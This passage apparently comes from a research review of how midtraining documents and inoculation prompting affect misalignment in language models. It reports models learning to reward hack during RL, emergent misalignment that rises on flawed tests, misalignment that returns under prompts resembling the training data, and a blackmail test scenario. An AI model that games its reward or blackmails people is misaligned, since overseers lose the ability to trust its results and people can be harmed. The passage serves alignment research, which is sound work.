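Jose and Stastny's two experiments differed both in whether the association was new and in what the documents were meant to do. The consequentialist documents encouraged a trait to spread from reward hacking, while the other set tried to stop one from spreading. Prevention may be harder even when the association is recent. To separate this explanation from the age and strength of the association, a researcher could implant an association between hacking and some neutral trait, try to remove it with a second set of documents, and then run the RL. If removal failed there too, the age and strength of the original association would not be the main problem. Jose and Stastny used only one model and one set of programming problems, and they acknowledge that reward hacking may be an unusual case because pretraining data connects it so closely with misalignment.

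The model may also have recalled the documents poorly, since the researchers used the tag and web pages that Højmark and colleagues removed. But the RL prompt described reward hacking in detail, which should have been a strong cue. The model also learned to hack faster than the original model did, so it was probably using something from the documents. Poor recall, like a weak dose, would also leave misalignment unchanged instead of raising it.

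The documents could also have caused harm because the model recognized them as false. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found more misalignment in models trained to give answers that they still represented as false. This effect could explain the bad behavior before RL, but it doesn't easily explain why misalignment rose so much more on the flawed tests than on the repaired ones.

The instruction in the training prompt may have worked for reasons that have little to do with believing that reward hacking is acceptable. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about the planet Venus, sometimes kept traits from appearing under other prompts. The models had learned to show the trait mainly when the training prompt was present. An inoculation prompt often suppressed the unwanted trait much less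 when the researchers used thousands of different wordings of it.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) got similar protection without an instruction. They trained a set of LoRA matrices on the unwanted trait, attached it to the model while a second set learned the task, then discarded the first set. Because the first set already produces the trait, the second is under less pressure to learn it. An instruction to hack may work the same way. An implanted belief may never have been a good substitute for either, because it stays in the weights after training, whereas the developer can remove an instruction or an adapter.

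The wording of the instruction matters too. Jose and Stastny's ordinary RL runs also had a fixed prompt, and the model became misaligned anyway. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026), prompts that elicit the unwanted trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did. The strongest lowered it from about 7% to 0.3% or less. These results don't show that the model has to believe the prompt for it to work.

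The protection may also be less complete than it looks. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that prompts resembling an inoculation prompt can bring the misalignment back, even if they mean the opposite. Diluting bad training data with good data had a similar weakness. GPT-4o fine-tuned on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of code. A developer who relies on inoculation should therefore also test the model with prompts that resemble the training data.

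### Where the effects of midtraining lasted and where they faded

*Model Spec Midtraining*, which Jose and Stastny cite, partially tests the distinction between adding a belief and overriding one. Li and colleagues used documents to link unrelated traits, such as a taste for certain cheeses and pro-American values. Later training on one trait then brought out the other. This matches the consequentialism experiment, since the association was new in both.

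They also cite Khursheed and colleagues, who tried to prevent emergent misalignment in models trained to help with any request. Adding synthetic documents to fine-tuning on conversations based on a written constitution did not help. The models trained on the documents showed more of the kind of misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Korbak, Raymond and colleagues followed the effects of midtraining through a realistic training process. They started from a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about AI systems that choose well, and a second on the same number about AI systems that choose badly. A third copy had no midtraining. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without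 any safety training.

The effect depended on how closely the test resembled the documents:

| Test | Result after reasoning training |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions like those behind the documents | Good examples best, bad examples worst |
| Conversations | Both midtrained models similar, and at least as good as the third |
| Tasks in which the model acts as an agent | No significant difference on average |

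Even on the multiple-choice questions, the differences were smaller than the ones Tice and colleagues reported. The conversation results had two exceptions, a blackmail scenario where the model with good examples did better and a test of concern for human well-being where the model with bad examples did better. The researchers suggest that training on documents about alignment made the subject more salient, whatever the AI in the document chose. Further RL improved all three models on most of the conversation tests.

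These results are compatible with the lasting effect that Tice and colleagues found after assistant training, because that study measured the effect with the same kind of multiple-choice question. They are harder to explain by adding and overriding alone, because both sets of documents were meant to change what the model expects of AI systems, and both had less effect on tests that were less like the documents. Resemblance between the training documents and the later situation also seems to matter, as it did in the moral-persons experiment.

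The order of training can also determine whether an effect lasts. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a behavior into a model and used replay to protect its score on a science test. Mixing in the replay from the start preserved both the behavior and the score, while adding it afterwards restored the score but weakened the behavior. This result concerns a behavior, not a factual belief, but it is a reason to mix assistant conversations into a set of news documents instead of saving them for a later stage.

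Teaching a model about Burnham's appointment as prime minister mostly requires adding an association, but it also requires some overriding because undated old text still links the office to Starmer. To test which association the model uses in later training, a developer could train the updated and original models on two articles, each about an unnamed prime minister opening a hospital. One would be dated November 2025 and the other November 2026. The developer would then ask who opened each hospital. The updated model should answer Starmer for the first and Burnham for the second. If it answers Starmer for both, it is still using the old fact to interpret new text, even if it names Burnham whenever someone asks who the prime minister is.
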